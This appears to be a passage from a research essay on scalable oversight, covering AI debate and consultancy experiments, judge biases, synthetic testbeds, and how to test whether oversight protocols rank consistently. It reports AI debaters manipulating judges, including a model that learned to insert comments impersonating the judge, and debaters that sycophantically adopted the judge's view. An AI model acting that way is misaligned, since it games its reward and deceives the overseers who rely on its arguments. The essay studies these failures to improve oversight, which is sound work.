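A persuasive speaker can do little with a formula, because there is no authority to cite and no inconvenient passage to leave out. Both tactics matter in consultancies about real texts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. *Confirmation Bias* describes a 2024 comparison in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

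But debaters can manipulate judges even in exact subjects such as mathematics. When Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. A judge who can't check everything has to take some things on trust, and a debater can exploit that trust.

An experimenter can measure how presentation and persuasion affect judges' accuracy by preparing the same modules in three versions: bare clauses, stories, and stories in which the debaters may also invent context and appeal to experts. The logic and the right answers are the same in all three, so any drop in accuracy from the second version to the third is due to the extra freedom to persuade. This comparison would still understate the problem for subjects that people care about, because judges have no strong feelings about invented details such as whether a baker owns a cat.

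### Questions with no agreed answer

Some questions have no right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They began with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which all four debating models held the same position when the question was reworded. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. Since they couldn't compute the judge's accuracy, they measured what influenced its verdicts.

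When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. The judge also tended to pick the same side of a question no matter which model defended it, with 84.5% agreement over 24 verdicts per question. If that figure is the share of verdicts for the side that won more often, coin flips would give about 58%. Carro and colleagues attribute the agreement largely to the judge's prior beliefs, but it could also arise because one side had better arguments. Without right answers to the questions, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

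The debating models also adapted to the judge. When the instructions described a judge who disagreed with them, they often chose to defend the judge's view. They won more often when they argued for what they believed, but GPT-5 rated their arguments against their beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Ratings of argument quality may therefore be a poor substitute for known answers.

Composed tasks let an experimenter measure the second speaker's advantage in a debate over a parity question and calculate how much it lowers accuracy. A protocol that removes the advantage there might also remove it from debates about morals, but the experimenter still wouldn't know what a correct verdict on a moral dilemma would be.

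### People and models as judges

Judges already have opinions on many real questions, but not on artificial ones such as the parity of 16 random formulas. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, studies how debate changes opinions that judges already hold. The experimenters wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 human participants picked a statement before and after the debate or consultancy. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

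| Judge | Protocol | Right before | Right after | Significant change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
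| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The result for people is less secure than the first row suggests. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the difference in final accuracy could easily be chance, and so could the debate group's low starting point. A group that scored 41% by guessing would tend to move back towards 50% if it guessed again. The evidence is stronger with the participants who read a debate before discussing it with others included. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, and the discussion did not raise it further. Across both sets of debate readers, about 61% were right after the debate, which is clearly better than guessing.

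The comparison with models is harder to interpret because, without special instructions, the commercial models picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before any debate, which left little to correct. To make the models start with wrong answers, the experimenters told them to answer from a mistaken point of view, but to change their answers if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that kept its wrong answer may have judged the arguments weak, or it may just have been following the instruction to answer from a mistaken point of view.

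Increasing the number of model judges from three to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. Those panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models.

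The study is also a limited guide to difficult oversight because its questions require specialist knowledge but little reasoning, and no domain experts checked the statements. A composed task could test the difference between people and models more cleanly, because neither can have read about a new puzzle. The experimenter would show each judge an initial answer that is wrong half the time, ask for an opinion, and then run the debate. If people still corrected themselves more often than models, the models' prior knowledge couldn't explain the difference.

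### From checkable tasks to fuzzy ones

Bowkis and colleagues consider AI systems that do alignment research to estimate whether the next system is safe. Even if every piece of research is right, combining the pieces can go wrong because they may share a flaw. Standard composition rules leave this difficulty out. With parity, for example, a judge who knows the 16 bits can compute the answer in a few seconds.

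Favourable results from several tests can be much weaker evidence of safety if the tests might share a flaw. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of ten tests gives a favourable result 80% of the time if the system is safe and 40% of the time if it isn't. If the tests are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds that the system is safe by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the probability that it is safe is 99.9%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on a false assumption that makes every result favourable. Ten favourable results then have probability 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.197 if the system is safe and 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.100 if it isn't, so the probability that the system is safe is 66%.

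A builder can generate problems of this kind, compute the right probability exactly, and vary how likely the shared flaw is. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing AI agents on sets of correlated events for the same reason. In real research, though, the judge has no list of possible shared flaws, and finding them is much of the work.

They also describe a circularity that applies to any artificial task. Suppose a developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. Nobody can reliably grade such designs, so the developer trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This may not help if the existing tests measure honesty badly. To find out whether it helped, the developer would have to grade the experiment designs, which nobody can reliably do. People can grade writing, and developers train on those grades, so the fact that models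 trained mostly on checkable tasks also write well doesn't show that such training carries over to tasks nobody can grade.

The closest thing to a direct test of transfer comes from weak-to-strong training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues took methods that Claude agents had found on a chat dataset and tried them on mathematics and code. The best method worked on both. Anthropic reports that the second-best recovered 75% of the performance gap on mathematics but made results on code worse. That method relied on the strong model's own initial guesses, which were poorer on code. When the team applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, performance rose by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's opinions badly, but they also conclude that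 such methods tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents used to find them.

In a later and more encouraging report from Anthropic (2026), agents looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The methods they found carried over to a separate benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times larger. None of these tests started from generated puzzles, and the step from those to real work is presumably larger.

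Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of task that are still fuzzy but have known answers. One is work that specialists can judge but non-specialists can't, as in sandwiching. The other is research completed after the model's training cutoff. Both are too slow and scarce for tuning a protocol, but an experimenter could use them to test one that has done well on composed tasks.

### Scores that rise with capability

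Ren and colleagues found that scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two datasets commonly used in oversight research, closely track general capability. They combined 12 standard benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each dataset. The correlation was 77.7% for GPQA and 88.8% for QuALITY, both higher than the 67.5% average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves. They count correlations below 40% as low.

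These figures measure how well models answer the questions on their own, which the strong system in an oversight experiment must be able to do. Composed puzzles would very likely show a similar correlation. A more useful test is to keep the judge fixed, vary the strong system, and see whether the protocol's gain over showing the judge only the answer rises with the strong system's capability.

The UK AI Security Institute wants tasks that don't get easier in this way. It asks for realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems, such as those that might arise when AI systems do research and development. Scores on these stand-ins should stay flat or fall as models grow. The institute knows of no earlier work on this. It also asks for a benchmark for grading research advice, with evidence that scores don't simply follow progress from more computing power and from training on checkable tasks.

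Composed puzzles meet this request badly because they are unrealistic and developers can train models on them directly, using programs to check the answers. However, some oversight scores on them can stay flat as debaters improve. In the earlier 64-module task with one hidden error, the judge can't exceed 56.25% if the debaters can't solve the modules and the judge opens only eight, and better debaters don't change this as long as the clauses stay hidden. Sycophancy is a more natural example. Among the models that Ren and colleagues tested, the more capable ones tended to resist it less, with a correlation of −66.8% between capability and resistance.

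### Arguments as random graphs

A composed task has whatever structure its builder chooses. Synthetic scalable oversight, a 2026 proposal, instead tries to copy the structure of real problems and leave out everything else, including language. It proposes generating large random graphs with statistics that match data from real work, training tiny agents inside them, and seeing which rules work best as the graphs grow. The proposal presents this as a middle way between experiments on existing questions, which are limited to what people or current models can solve, and proofs about debate, whose assumptions are hard to check in practice.

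So far they have run it only on cooperation in theorem proving, which works as follows:

1. Each theorem has two nodes, one for the claim that it is true and one for the claim that it is false. The program decides which is right and hides this from the agents.
2. Weighted links show how much a proof of one claim would help to prove another. New nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many links, so a few theorems become central.
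3. Each agent sees only a few theorems at a time. It can try to prove a claim, propose new theorems or estimate whether a claim is true, and it chooses what to share with the others.
4. A mechanism, which is a rule for handing out rewards, encourages the agents to prove or disprove certain target theorems.

The agents' networks have fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, compared with billions in a language model. Dozens of complete training runs take minutes on one machine with eight graphics processors, which makes it practical to search for good mechanisms automatically. Each candidate mechanism was a network with fewer than 500 parameters. An evolutionary search over about 4,000 candidates found one whose agents solved targets more efficiently than agents under three hand-designed rules: a shared reward for each target, a prediction market, and a bounty for proving anything. The winning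 mechanism may be hard to interpret. It also needs testing on fresh graphs, because with so many candidates, luck may explain part of its lead.

The developers say that making the graphs realistic is the most important and hardest step. Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, is an obvious source of data, but it leaves out duplicate proofs and useless theorems. In a simulation without useless theorems, paying agents for any proof would look like a good rule. Asking language models to list many claims related to a problem, and how strongly they are connected, gives a less selective sample but costs more. The developers haven't yet tried the trained agents together with real language models, which they consider the ultimate test of whether a simulation is accurate.

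The debate testbed exists only as a design. It uses a graph in which each node is a claim and the links represent how the judge thinks the claims bear on one another. The true answer is defined as what the judge would conclude from the whole graph. Two debaters who can see the whole graph take turns adding claims, and the judge computes a probability from those claims alone. Debate works well if this probability is close to the one the judge would compute from the whole graph.

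Suppose the judge starts at even odds on whether a drug works, and there are three independent claims. One multiplies the odds by 4, and the others divide them by 3 and by 2. All three together give odds of 4/6, or a probability of 40%, so by this definition the drug probably doesn't work. If each debater can make only one claim, they choose their strongest, and the judge ends at odds of 4/3, or 57%. With a second turn, the sceptic can also make the claim that halves the odds, and the judge reaches the right answer.

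This definition of truth suits questions with no agreed answer, because it requires only a judge. But it hides the judge's systematic errors. If the judge overrates the first claim and multiplies the odds by 8, the whole graph gives odds of 8/6, or a probability of 57%, and that counts as the truth. A protocol that exactly reproduces the judge's mistake then gets a perfect score. In a composed task, the right answer doesn't depend on the judge, so the same mistake would count against the protocol.

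In the simplest version, debaters also know every possible claim, so obfuscated arguments can't arise. The judge never miscalculates, which excludes much of persuasion. The developers suggest letting debaters discover claims gradually, as the theorem-proving agents do. They also outline a search for new debate protocols and a version in which debaters run simulated experiments, but report no results for either.

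### Whether protocols rank the same

The developers' most important milestone is a simulated debate in which protocols rank in the same order as they do in ordinary-language debates. The same test would settle much of the argument about composed tasks, because an experimenter choosing between protocols mainly needs to know which is best.

Five protocols (open consultancy, two independent consultants, a single critique, debate with rebuttals, and prover-estimator debate) can be ranked in 120 orders, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly with probability 1/120, or 0.8%. Four other orders differ from a given ranking by only one swap of neighbours, so the chance of matching to within one such swap is 5/120, or 4.2%. With three protocols, two unrelated rankings would match exactly with probability 1/6.

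These odds hold only if nobody could have guessed the order in advance. If the list included the judge alone and a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time, most people would put those two last without running anything. The artificial and natural rankings would then agree on the other three by chance one time in six. The experimenter should therefore choose protocols whose order is hard to predict, and publish the artificial ranking before running the natural tasks.

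Noise alone can make two rankings of the same protocols disagree. If two protocols differ by one percentage point, their order will change from sample to sample. To allow for this, the experimenter can split the natural tasks into random halves, rank the protocols on each half, and see how well the two rankings agree. If the ranking from the artificial tasks agrees with these two about as well as they agree with each other, there is no sign that the artificial tasks favour different protocols.

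Rankings may also differ between natural tasks, as debate's uneven results with hidden and visible texts suggest. The test therefore needs several natural domains, with the same models, judge and word limits in each. If the rankings differ between these domains, no artificial task can match them all, and the experimenter should investigate which features of a task change the ranking.

No published study appears to have run this test. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares debate with a cooperative alternative, but with only two protocols, two rankings would agree half the time by chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that covered debate, the party game Mafia, hidden flaws in code, and wargames. For a given gap in skill, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but each game had its own task,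 so the results can't separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of the task.

EleutherAI tried several methods for weak-to-strong training, and only one, a training term that rewards confidence, showed possible signs of consistent improvement. A ranking of the other methods on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other protocols. Their agent score difference would give all five protocols a common scale, but it can only be calculated when the answers are known. The half of the test that uses natural tasks would therefore have to draw on work that specialists have checked or research that was recently finished.
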